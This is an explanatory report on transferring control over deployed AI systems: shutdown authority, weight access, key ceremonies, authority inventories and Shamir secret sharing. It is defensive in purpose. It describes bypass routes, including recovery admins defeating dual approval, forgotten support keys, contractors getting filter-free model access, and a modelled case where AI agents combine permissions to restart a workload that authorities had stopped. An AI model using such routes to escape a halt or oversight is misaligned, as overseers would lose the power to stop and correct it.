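# Procedures for transferring control authority over deployed AI systems

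## What is handed over when control of an AI system changes hands

Control authority over a deployed AI system is the recognised and technically effective power to change it, copy it, release it or stop it. At a company that runs a large model, some engineers and managers hold this power. They pass it on when people change jobs, when firms merge and, occasionally, when an employer locks out somebody it no longer trusts. Passwords, cryptographic keys, files and duties then move to new people while the system keeps serving its users.

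"Recognised" and "technically effective" are separate conditions, and it is easy to meet one without the other. A board can appoint a head of operations who has no working login, and a contractor whose job ended in spring may still have an administrator account in autumn. Effective authority means what a person or system can actually do, including through recovery, support and administrator routes, whatever the official policy is. A transfer that changes only the organisation chart therefore does not change who has effective authority.

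Much of the practical experience with such transfers comes from cryptography. Banks, governments and the bodies that run the internet have long passed secret keys between people who do not fully trust one another, and they have developed devices and rules for this. Those methods only partly apply to AI systems.

### Three powers

A hypothetical developer has one model, which it runs in two data centres. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fill 1 terabyte. An operations group has controlled the model since launch. At noon on 1 March, the group will hand everything over to a new control unit with seven custodians, each of whom will hold one part of the unit's secrets and credentials. Some customers use the model as a chatbot, and others use it as an agent that works through long tasks with access to their files and accounts.

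The operations group has three powers to give up:

- Operator privileges are the rights to change how the deployed model runs: its instructions, safeguards, version, tools and credentials. An engineer uses them when she edits the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
- Weight access is the ability to read, copy or decrypt the weights. An engineer uses it when he copies the 1-terabyte file to a backup disk.
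- Shutdown authority is the power to halt the system and to decide whether it may start again. A duty manager uses it when she stops every agent at three in the morning because one has begun deleting customers' files, and keeps them off until somebody finds the cause.

People often hold one of these without the others. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits what a company controls when it uses a vendor's model over a managed connection. The company controls its case and transaction data and can log the model's tool use at its own gateway. It cannot patch the model, and the vendor may update it. So the company has some of the operator privileges, and the vendor has the rest, along with the weights. The paper describes this position as common among regulated importers of AI.

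At the invented developer, a storage administrator may be able to read the weights in a backup but have no control over the running service. A building engineer can stop the model in one hall by cutting power to the servers there, but he has no say in whether it restarts, so he holds at most half of shutdown authority.

Access to the weights is the only one of the three powers that brings the other two with it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) note that a developer can monitor use of a model it hosts, limit that use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Toh and Jain are arguing against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but the point also applies to a single private copy on a departing engineer's disk. Given enough hardware, whoever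 has that copy can change it, run it and stop it.

### Keys, devices and ceremonies

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data into unreadable data. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination. In NIST's strict usage, a wrapping key encrypts other keys, but here the term also covers a key that encrypts a model's weights file. The invented developer encrypts its stored copies of the weights with such a key, so control of those copies depends on control of the key, which is a very small secret.

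Signing uses a private key, which the owner keeps to sign with, and a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. If a developer sets up its servers to load only model versions with a valid signature, the holder of the private key has an important operator privilege. The signing key with the best-documented procedures is the root KSK, the key-signing key at the top of the internet's secured domain name system. IANA manages it, as part of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. Computers around the world rely on the public half, so IANA can replace the key only by a key rollover, in which a new trusted key replaces the old one while those computers keep working.

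A valuable key is usually kept in a hardware security module, or HSM. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry defines it as a physical device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic processing. The module can therefore sign data without the key leaving it. The modules that hold the root KSK never connect to a network. They can destroy the key automatically if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a participant in the signing sessions.

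A hardware security module protects a key against thieves, but it does not stop an authorised person from misusing it. Two arrangements address that risk, and people often confuse them. Split knowledge means that no single person knows enough to reconstruct a secret. Dual control means that an action needs two or more people, whether or not a secret is divided between them. A vault with two locks uses dual control without split knowledge. *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement by the AI developer Anthropic, describes another such system, in which no engineer has standing access to critical systems and each must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason. Split knowledge can also exist without lasting dual control, which is more dangerous because once the holders have combined their parts, anyone who keeps the assembled key can use it alone.

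For keys that people generate, carry or load by hand, the *dual control* entry from the payment-card industry's PCI Security Standards Council requires both a cryptographic split and an approval system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, would let a laboratory choose either one for operations on the weights of frontier models, as long as one of the people involved is a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Under NIST's *dual authorization* entry, each of the two people must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step. A colleague who approves every request without reading it adds very little security.

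Each part of a divided secret or credential is a share, and the person who holds it is its custodian. Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n custodians can act together, but fewer than k cannot. A proper scheme is much better than cutting a password into pieces, because each piece leaves less of the password to guess. NIST's entry for *split knowledge* requires that k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length. One organisation may well want several thresholds. In IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven outside officers can activate the hardware security module (HSM), but rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven share holders.

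A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded and witnessed session in which people create, use, move or destroy a critical key. It consists largely of reading out serial numbers and checking seals. A witness attests to what they saw during the session, while an auditor gives a formal opinion on whether the people in charge followed their stated controls.

### Five occasions for a transfer

How hard a transfer is depends mostly on two things: whether the outgoing holder helps, and how much time there is.

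Planned rotation is the mildest case. The organisation replaces keys, or the people who hold them, on a schedule, and if something goes wrong it can usually wait a week and try again. The hypothetical handover of 1 March is a planned rotation, though a large one.

A custodian may also resign, retire or fall ill between rotations, on a date the organisation does not choose. Only that person's part then has to move, perhaps one smartcard or one key to a deposit box. This handover could easily be neglected, because nothing visibly breaks if nobody collects the card. At IANA, a named security function organises such handovers and requires every holder of a recovery share to prove once a year that they still have it.

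When a new organisation takes over, after a merger or at the end of a contract, it brings its own staff and equipment and has no particular reason to trust the old operator's. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025), the old operator therefore never hands over the private key. The successor generates a new key with its own equipment, then brings that equipment to a signing ceremony alongside the old operator's to begin a rollover. It takes over after a successful rollover and 30 days' notice. The old operator hands over its relevant logs and audit information but need not disclose what it considers proprietary unless audits require it, so the successor has to write its own procedures.

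In an emergency, the remedy depends on what has gone wrong. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) distinguishes compromise, where IANA can no longer keep the key secure, from loss, where IANA can no longer access it. IANA has to revoke a compromised key because it still works. It can't do this with a lost key, which would have to sign its own revocation, and operators of the computers that check signatures may have to install the replacement by hand. Theft of the equipment counts as both compromise and loss, since the thief may have the key and IANA may not. IANA maintains the ability to publish an interim key within 48 hours. An AI developer can face either problem. It needs to lock out an intruder who has a working administrator account, but it needs to restore access for a team that can't log in to stop its own model. A measure that fixes one problem can easily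 worsen the other.

When an organisation removes a suspected bad actor, it cuts access first, preferably before the suspect hears of it, and only then decides who will do the work. Thiergart and colleagues provide for suspending access as soon as signs of insider risk emerge. In a friendly transfer, by contrast, the new holder's access can begin before the old holder's ends. The organisation also cannot rely on the suspect to list honestly what he or she holds. An accusation is also a good way to seize control, so whoever orders the removal should not receive the suspect's powers.

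More than one of these occasions can apply to the same transfer. For example, a custodian may resign on good terms and come under suspicion later that day, after someone reads the access logs.

### Three tests of a good transfer

After a good transfer, the new holder can control the system, the old holder no longer can, and other people can check both. If the new holder cannot control the system, there may be nobody left who can stop it when necessary. If the old holder still can, two parties have control and the company probably knows about only one of them. Without outside checks, everyone else has to trust the people who would gain most from giving a false account.

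The end of IANA's transfer plan includes all three. ICANN first confirms that the successor's systems and processes work, and the predecessor must then destroy the old private key. Destroying the key first could leave a period in which nobody could sign anything.

The new holder can show fairly easily that she can act, by signing a fresh message in front of witnesses or by stopping and restarting a test server. Showing that the old holder can no longer act is much harder, because no demonstration rules out a hidden copy of the key. Cryptographers have two ways around this. They can keep the key inside a hardware security module (HSM) for its whole life and have witnesses watch its destruction, which is only as convincing as the device and the witnesses. Or everyone who relied on the old signing key can stop accepting it, which makes any leftover copy useless. Rejecting the key gives stronger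 protection, since it works even if the old holder lied about keeping a copy.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, calls for a log of who or what was in control, when authority changed, what information supported the transfer, and whether the recipient assumed control. The last entry is easy to leave out, but without it both sides may fail to act because each expects the other to.

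### Why a model is harder to hand over than a key

An HSM can hold a signing key from its creation to its destruction. The root KSK leaves its device only in encrypted form, for backup and for transport between sites, and is 2,048 bits (256 bytes) long. The invented developer's weights are about four billion times larger, and no equivalent of the HSM exists for them yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field most needs. A tamper-proof module for weights, which still has to be designed and built, ranked eighth in importance.

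The weights are also difficult to protect while in use, because accelerators (the specialised chips that run models) need them in usable form to answer even a single question. A service with many customers needs them on many machines at once. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data sits there unencrypted during computation. Chip makers offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which isolates a chip's memory from the rest of the machine. It usually comes with attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which machine and software are running. But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that confidential computing guards accelerator memory through access controls without encrypting the contents at runtime, and that a single unprotected machine in the group is enough to break the protection. Thiergart and colleagues also note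 that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

Model weights cannot be revoked the way signing keys can. Revoking a signing key works because other people stop honouring it, but a copy of the weights runs on any suitable hardware, for whoever has it, for as long as they like. Copying 1 terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Even if the operations group handed over the wrapping key in a faultless ceremony on 1 March, an engineer who had made an unencrypted test copy in January would still have the model. Showing that the old holder cannot act therefore means accounting for every copy anyone has ever made. Preventing copies is far easier than finding them afterwards, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how much data can leave the rooms where the weights are in use.

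A model also differs from a key in that it may be in the middle of a task when control changes hands. At noon on 1 March, one of the invented developer's agents may be halfway through moving a customer's accounts from one database to another, using credentials that the operations group issued and following instructions that the group wrote. If the group cancels those credentials at noon, half the accounts may end up in each database. If it leaves them valid, it keeps effective authority over that task for the rest of the afternoon.

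This problem is more dangerous in robotics, because a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a load can hurt somebody. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover cover the current state, the active task, any hazard, the actions still available and the time left to respond, and that an interrupted system resume only after somebody has renewed its authority. The same list would be useful to the seven custodians. At noon they need the keys, but they also need to know which tasks are running, what each one has already changed, and which are safe to interrupt.

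## Listing who can act on the system now

A handover starts with a list of everyone who can act on the system today. The hypothetical developer cannot transfer a power to its seven custodians on 1 March if nobody knows the power exists. The organisation chart does not show effective authority, so the list also has to cover what people could do by breaking a rule or resetting a colleague's password.

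It helps to list actions, such as "copy the weights in readable form", rather than job titles, such as "head of infrastructure", because an investigator can trace an action from start to finish. For each action, she asks who can do it in the ordinary way, and then who else could get the same result by repairing, updating, resetting or restoring something.

### Routes that a job title hides

If a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's administrators control the layer beneath all of the developer's software, and some of them have physical access to the hardware. They have no accounts in the developer's approval system, so a search of that system will miss them. It may also miss vendor support keys, such as a login that the maker of a storage device keeps on it for remote repairs. Such a login can go unused for years and belong to no one on the developer's payroll.

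Account recovery is easy to overlook because it looks like clerical work. Even if a developer requires two engineers to approve every copy of the weights, one administrator who can reset both engineers' passwords and replace their security keys can act as both of them.

Build systems assemble new software, test it, sign it and send it to the servers. Whoever administers the build system can therefore deploy a weaker safeguard with a valid signature, without holding the signing key. Someone with no access to the live service may be able to copy its weights from a backup, and restoring an old backup can bring back deleted accounts.

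Automated agents with standing credentials, meaning logins that stay valid, can also act on the system. A script that restarts crashed servers at night needs such a login, and it keeps running after its author has left the company. AI developers now have many agents of this kind that are more capable than scripts. Anthropic, for example, has described heavy internal use of its model Claude Opus 4.6 for coding, data generation and other agentic work.

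People can also obtain credentials they were never meant to have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any model weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

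### Working out who can make something happen

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives a method for this kind of search. The method starts with one concrete action, such as a particular payment, and counts it as done only when the change itself occurs. Requests, approvals and commands are earlier steps, and any of them can happen without the payment going through.

Next they sort the components into trust domains. A trust domain contains all the components that share an administrator, update mechanism, set of keys or other point of control. Machines in different cities belong to the same domain if the same person can update them, and a device can belong to more than one domain if different people actually control different parts of it.

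The analyst then lists every complete route to the action, including routes that pass through updates, recovery or maintenance. Write Req(w) for the set of trust domains that route w needs. A group of domains X has execution authority (EA) over an action a under this condition:

EA(X, a) holds if and only if some feasible route w to a has Req(w) ⊆ X.

A group can act on the system if it includes everyone whose cooperation is needed for at least one route. The most useful result is the list of minimal groups, those that could not act without every one of their members. If a minimal group has only one member, that person can act alone.

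Their AI-agent example is a transfer of money between two accounts. It has four components: the agent, a policy service, a boundary that accepts or refuses the transfer, and the interface to the ledger. The example has two versions, and a diagram of the components would look the same in both. In the first, domain A administers all four components, along with their updates and recovery, so Req(w) = {A}. The agent's side can authorise the transfer and carry it out. In the second, an independent domain B controls the boundary, its acceptance rule and the posting to the ledger, so Req(w) = {A, B}. A can still propose and authorise the transfer and send the command, but cannot post it. B can post transfers but has no valid request of its own.

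Approval rules can be weak for the same reason. In a payment system where two of three people must approve, Wu and colleagues find that the three count as only one domain if they share a way of recovering credentials. They also separate nine kinds of authority: to propose, authorise, approve, command, decide under a policy, change the policy, veto, execute, and control the evidence. An inventory could easily miss the power to change the policy, which lets someone edit the approval rule instead of getting approval, and the power over the evidence, which lets someone delete logs and so control what others believe happened.

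For a supposedly independent check, Wu and colleagues have four tests. Applied to the invented developer's rule that a colleague must approve any copy of the weights, they come out like this:

- Can the engineer who wants the copy change the rule?
- Can he supply the approval himself, for example from a second account?
- Can he switch the check off?
- Can he get the copy by a route that never meets the check?

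A yes to any of them means that the colleague is not an independent safeguard.

Wu and colleagues work for the company that makes Havenlon, the protocol they analyse at greatest length, but their result is not especially favourable to it. The ordinary route to an action needs five trust domains, while a route through certificate replacement needs only three. Maintenance routes will often be the weak ones, because engineers build them for use when the normal controls have failed. The method cannot find a route the analyst has left out. The cases are also paper models, so there is no evidence yet on how long the analysis takes at a real company or how much it misses.

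### When no single entry looks dangerous

A list that covers each person or agent separately can miss what they are able to do in combination. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines whether civilian authorities could keep their legal powers but lose control of military computing infrastructure that AI agents help to run. In the paper's model, the government has stopped a high-risk workload. A scheduling agent is allowed to label the workload critical and create a standby copy, and a continuity agent is allowed to restart critical workloads that have one. Together they can restart the stopped workload while each follows its own rules. None of the five agents in the model can do this alone from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can. Sahoo and Shenk derived this result by hand for a system they designed, so it shows that such combinations are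 possible but doesn't show how common they are.

They define effective control by four abilities. Whoever has it can see the relevant state accurately enough, issue an authenticated instruction, have it carried out in time, and verify the result with evidence that does not come wholly from the controlled system. Legal authority without these is "nominal control". They then list findings that would defeat a claim that civilians are in control:

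- a shared store that agents can write to and nobody has registered;
- a provider's support key that is missing from the inventory;
- a recovery service that depends on the same identity system as production;
- an untested model update;
- a convention that reviewers cannot reconstruct;
- an exercise in which officials cannot identify who may lawfully give the order.

A company could use nearly the same list, with its custodians in place of the officials. The support key is the most instructive entry, because one forgotten login is enough to make the whole claim false. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want an inventory of agents, services, people, credentials, delegation rules, stored data and providers' control paths, and want somebody to compare it with what is actually running. Interviews alone will miss anything people have forgotten.

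### What AI developers publish about access to weights

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 adds those organisations' top-priority operations. Developers and standards writers have since built on the scale. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, adds detail to the top level.

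Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own level and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Among more than 100 new controls, four bear directly on who can act:

- An automated system enforces the company's rule of time-limited access with a colleague's approval for anyone who needs the weights, and the employee must also authenticate with a physical security key.
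- Changes to sensitive code repositories need cryptographic signatures, some need additional reviews, and critical parts have designated owners.
- Company devices run only approved software.
- Limits on outbound bandwidth restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights.

Because the weights are large, the bandwidth limit makes them slow to copy. At 10 megabits per second, the hypothetical developer's file would take a little over nine days instead of 13 minutes, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until undetected theft became very difficult.

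According to the same report, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, so the model belongs on the list. The company also named "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work. Those exceptions belong on the list too, because they give people effective authority that the formal rules don't, and the outgoing team may be the only people who remember them.

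Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. By 2026, Anthropic had separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the firm plan is to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections, while security roughly at RAND's SL4 is an industry-wide recommendation for models with more dangerous capabilities. For models that can automate AI research, the company also recommends controls on employees and contractors up to and including the chief executive. An inventory at any company should cover the same people, because a chief executive who can order an administrator to bypass a control has effective authority over it.

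Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also used RAND's scale in its 2025 versions, from about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons to about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires security controls for models that the company rates as High capability. These documents set out what each developer intends to protect against. They don't list who has access, and no sensible company would publish that information.

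Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid helping attackers, although every full-time employee can read the full version. Anthropic has nevertheless been fairly open about shortcomings. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its security and monitoring processes, which it judged too small to pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitoring now covers most other internal use of frontier agents. A security blogger who read *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offline monitoring, which checks activity after the fact, still missed some employees and some use of sensitive clusters. An investigator who relied on those monitoring logs to find out who uses what would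 miss the same people.

### Do data-centre staff count as insiders?

In November 2025, a dispute arose over which attackers Anthropic's security promises covered. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

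Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many ordinary data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that if a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, an espionage team could alter access logs or redirect a new deployment to a machine of its choice, and then extract the weights from that machine. Habryka counts only Anthropic's own staff or, at most, its contractors as "insiders". He therefore concludes that Anthropic's security standard must protect against cloud providers' executives, and that the company is probably in breach of its commitments.

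Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the scenario was out of scope. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a wider reading, in which people outside the company can be insiders if they have authorised access. He also doubted that these firms had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. At that level of capability, he worried most about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

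Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three firms would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected more to the size of the excluded group, which he estimated grew from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000 on the wide reading. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but the two had different groups in mind. Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, while the written definition was based on access to *systems that process* weights, which many data-centre staff have. He was not sure why the policy used the broader wording.

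Habryka has the stronger argument about language. A reader of the 2025 policy would hardly guess that a Google executive might be one of Anthropic's insiders. A commenter who searched RAND's report found that almost every passage on insider threats mentions only employees, although one line seemed to allow for other people. It is much less clear whether anyone could carry out the theft, because the evidence that would settle the question is confidential. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for people without authorised access.

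An inventory can record separately whether each person may use the weights, can log in to a machine that processes them, or can touch that machine, without deciding who counts as an insider. It also lists a data-centre executive who has none of these kinds of access, because he can give orders to people who have them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording avoids the dispute over insiders. The law does not set a security level, so each developer chooses its own controls and must then follow them.

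Its incident-reporting rule treats unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident under that heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count the theft itself, along with deliberate malicious modification of weights. This would be a clear improvement, because a thief can keep a stolen model for months before using it to hurt anyone.

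The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories state which attackers they intend to withstand, and these must include insiders. For unreleased weights, the code calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them. This comes close to requiring the weight-access part of the inventory, but the developer still has to work out who can reach each copy.

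### The invented developer's list

Suppose that the invented developer owns one of its data centres and rents the other from a cloud provider. Its official policy names only the operations group. An investigator spends two weeks in February on the inventory and finds these holders of effective authority:

| Holder | Official role | What the holder can in fact do |
|---|---|---|
| Operations engineer | Runs the model | Change instructions and safeguards; copy readable weights with a colleague's approval |
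| Identity administrator | Resets lost logins | Take over both engineers' accounts and approve her own request |
| Build administrator | Maintains the release software | Put a changed model or safeguard into service with a valid signature |
| Storage administrator | Looks after backups | Copy the encrypted weights; read the test copy from January, which has no encryption |
| Cloud provider's staff | Maintain the rented machines | Stop the model at one site; possibly extract weights from memory |
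| Storage vendor's technician | Repairs devices remotely | Log in with a support key that the developer had forgotten |
| Overnight restart agent | Restarts failed servers | Bring the model back after somebody has stopped it |
| Customers' task agents | Work on customers' files | Keep acting after noon with credentials from the operations group |

For the action "copy the weights in readable form", the policy lists one minimal group, an engineer and an approving colleague. The table adds the identity administrator, who can do it alone, and the storage administrator, who can do it alone while the January copy exists. The cloud provider's staff may be another group, depending on how well the rented machines protect their memory. If the developer replaced only the operations group's logins on 1 March, all these other routes would stay open.

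Some people on the list will keep their jobs after the handover. If the identity administrator is one of them, the seven custodians need to decide whether she can still reset their own accounts. The restart agent could undo a halt without anyone intending it to. The investigator has to repeat the search shortly before noon on 1 March, because two weeks is enough time for an engineer to create another login.

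## Dividing a key so that no one holder can act

If one custodian keeps the only copy of the hypothetical developer's wrapping key, she can decrypt the stored weights by herself, and if she loses it, nobody can decrypt them. Giving a copy to each of the seven custodians would give a thief seven chances to steal one. Secret sharing avoids both problems by giving each custodian a share that is useless until it is combined with enough of the others.

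*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Every possible group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Even requiring any three of seven custodians would take 21 locks, with 15 keys for each custodian. Shamir's method achieves the same result with one number per person.

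### How Shamir's scheme works

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Shamir's scheme uses the secret to build a polynomial and gives each custodian one point on it. The dealer, meaning the person or program that divides the secret s, follows four steps:

1. Choose a prime number p that is larger than both s and the number of custodians. All the arithmetic is modulo p, which means dividing each result by p and keeping only the remainder.
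2. Choose k − 1 random numbers between 0 and p − 1, and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … that ends at the power k − 1.
3. Give custodian 1 the value f(1), custodian 2 the value f(2), and so on.
4. Destroy the random numbers and any spare copy of s.

The secret is f(0), which no custodian receives.

Suppose the secret is 7, the threshold is three and p is 17. The dealer draws 3 and 2 as the random numbers, so f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². Custodian 1 gets 7 + 3 + 2 = 12. Custodian 2 gets 7 + 6 + 8 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. Custodian 3 gets 7 + 9 + 18 = 34, which leaves 0. Custodians 4 to 7 get 0, 4, 12 and 7. Custodian 7's share is the same as the secret, but she cannot know this, because she was equally likely to get any number from 0 to 16 whatever the secret was.

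To recover the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add up the results. The multiplier for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other custodians j who are present. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which leaves 7 modulo 17.

A different trio would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

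Now suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 conspire. They can work out that the secret is 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 plus the third share, which is 7 plus the third share, modulo 17. If the third share is 0, the secret is 7, and if it is 10, the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all of those values are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random. The two conspirators therefore learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares, and a faster computer would not help them. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, proves by counting polynomials that any k − 1 shares are equally likely to take any values, whatever the secret is.

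The remainders are essential to this because, in ordinary arithmetic with the same kind of coefficients, a custodian with a share of 12 could tell that the secret was at most 12.

The procedure is the same for real keys, which are much longer. A 256-bit wrapping key needs a p of about 78 digits. Each share has to be at least as long as the secret, so dividing the weights themselves among seven people would produce 7 terabytes of shares, while dividing the wrapping key produces a few hundred bytes.

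Shamir's scheme is also easy to maintain. The dealer can add a custodian without changing anyone else's share, and can issue a new set of shares for the same secret when a custodian leaves. Shares from different sets cannot be combined to recover the secret, so custodians need to label them clearly.

### The moment when the key is whole

Shamir's main example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the device contains no secret information and so needs no protection against inspection.

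When a key is divided into shares, no one holder can act alone while the signing device is idle. But the device holds the complete key during each signature, so someone who had tampered with its software could save a copy and sign cheques alone from then on. The dealer, who creates the shares, could do the same before dividing the key.

Threshold signing avoids rebuilding the key. Each custodian uses a share to produce part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. This is easiest to see in a scheme called BLS, where the signer converts the message into an element H of a mathematical group and raises H to the power of the secret key. Suppose that H¹⁷ = 1, so that exponents also work modulo 17. The correct signature with the key 7 is H⁷. The first three custodians send in H¹², H⁴ and H⁰, and the earlier multipliers do the rest:

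(H¹²)³ × (H⁴)⁻³ × H⁰ = H²⁴ = H⁷.

Nobody ever calculates 7. The result is identical to a single holder's signature, so a server can check it with an ordinary public key. With a group this small, anyone could work back from H¹² to 12 by trial and error. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this. That guarantee is weaker than Shamir's because it depends on a mathematical problem staying hard.

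Threshold signing can be fast even with many custodians. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a BLS system for keys that people use perhaps once a year. With a 67-of-100 threshold, creating a backup takes 10 seconds, and recovery, which consists of producing a signature, takes less than 2 milliseconds.

Custodians can also create a shared key without a dealer. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira review how the trustees of electronic elections, who hold the keys that decrypt the results, create a joint key. In the simplest method, each trustee picks a secret number and publishes a matching public value. The joint secret is the sum of the secret numbers, but nobody ever computes it. However, a trustee who publishes last can choose a value that cancels out everyone else's, leaving a joint key that he alone controls. The usual defence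 is to make each trustee prove that he knows the secret behind his value. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published threshold protocol for elections was open to a version of this attack when most trustees were dishonest. The voting system Belenios, which cites that protocol, was not vulnerable because it requires an additional proof.

At the hypothetical developer, threshold signing would work well for the key that signs new model versions. It offers less protection for the wrapping key. The custodians can jointly authorise that key's release, but the machine that decrypts the weights must hold the whole key while it works, and it then also holds the decrypted weights.

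### Ordinary signatures plus a shared seal

A threshold protocol is usually designed for one signature scheme, which is a problem if that scheme turns out to be weak. In early December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not say which algorithms were affected. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) write in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that better algorithms are already available, but that industry urgently needs to adopt them.

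Replacing a signature scheme is harder when several people sign jointly. Porechna's *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (July 2026) points out that one family of standard signatures designed to survive quantum computers, the hash-based ones, is very expensive to use with a threshold. Threshold versions of another family, based on lattices, are still mostly a research topic. Porechna, who works for EternaX Labs, therefore leaves the signatures alone and puts the threshold somewhere else. The design is meant for companies that look after digital assets, and an operation goes ahead only if it passes two checks:

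- **Signatures:** at least k members have each signed their approval with an ordinary key of their own.
- **Seal:** at least k members have contributed to a correct seal, a number that is valid only for this operation.

The seal is k₁x + k₂, where x is a number computed from the operation, and k₁ and k₂ are secret numbers that the members hold as Shamir shares. Each member computes the formula with their shares, and interpolating k of the results gives the seal. The machine that enforces the rule checks each result against a commitment from the setup stage, so it does not have to store any secrets. Because an approval reveals the member's shares of that pair of secrets, each pair can be used for only one operation. Members prepare the pairs in bulk, and with 20 members and 10,000 pairs, each member sends about 12 megabytes.

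A thief who steals k signing keys could defeat a system that only counts signatures, but he cannot produce the seal unless he also has the shares, which members can store elsewhere. However, if all k members whose keys he stole have already approved something with a pair that is still unused, their shares are exposed and he can reuse them. Porechna recommends freezing such pairs as soon as anyone discovers a theft. Members can also change signature scheme one at a time by registering new keys.

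The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the seal with standard software, as they could a signature, so the design works only where an organisation can program the machine that carries out the operation. The invented developer could do this on the servers that load its models. The paper includes security proofs and a small demonstration program, but it does not settle which existing setup protocol meets its assumptions, so relying on the design for a frontier model would be premature.

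### Choosing k and n

A low threshold protects against absence, and a high one protects against collusion. If each of n custodians is available with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them are available is

P = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

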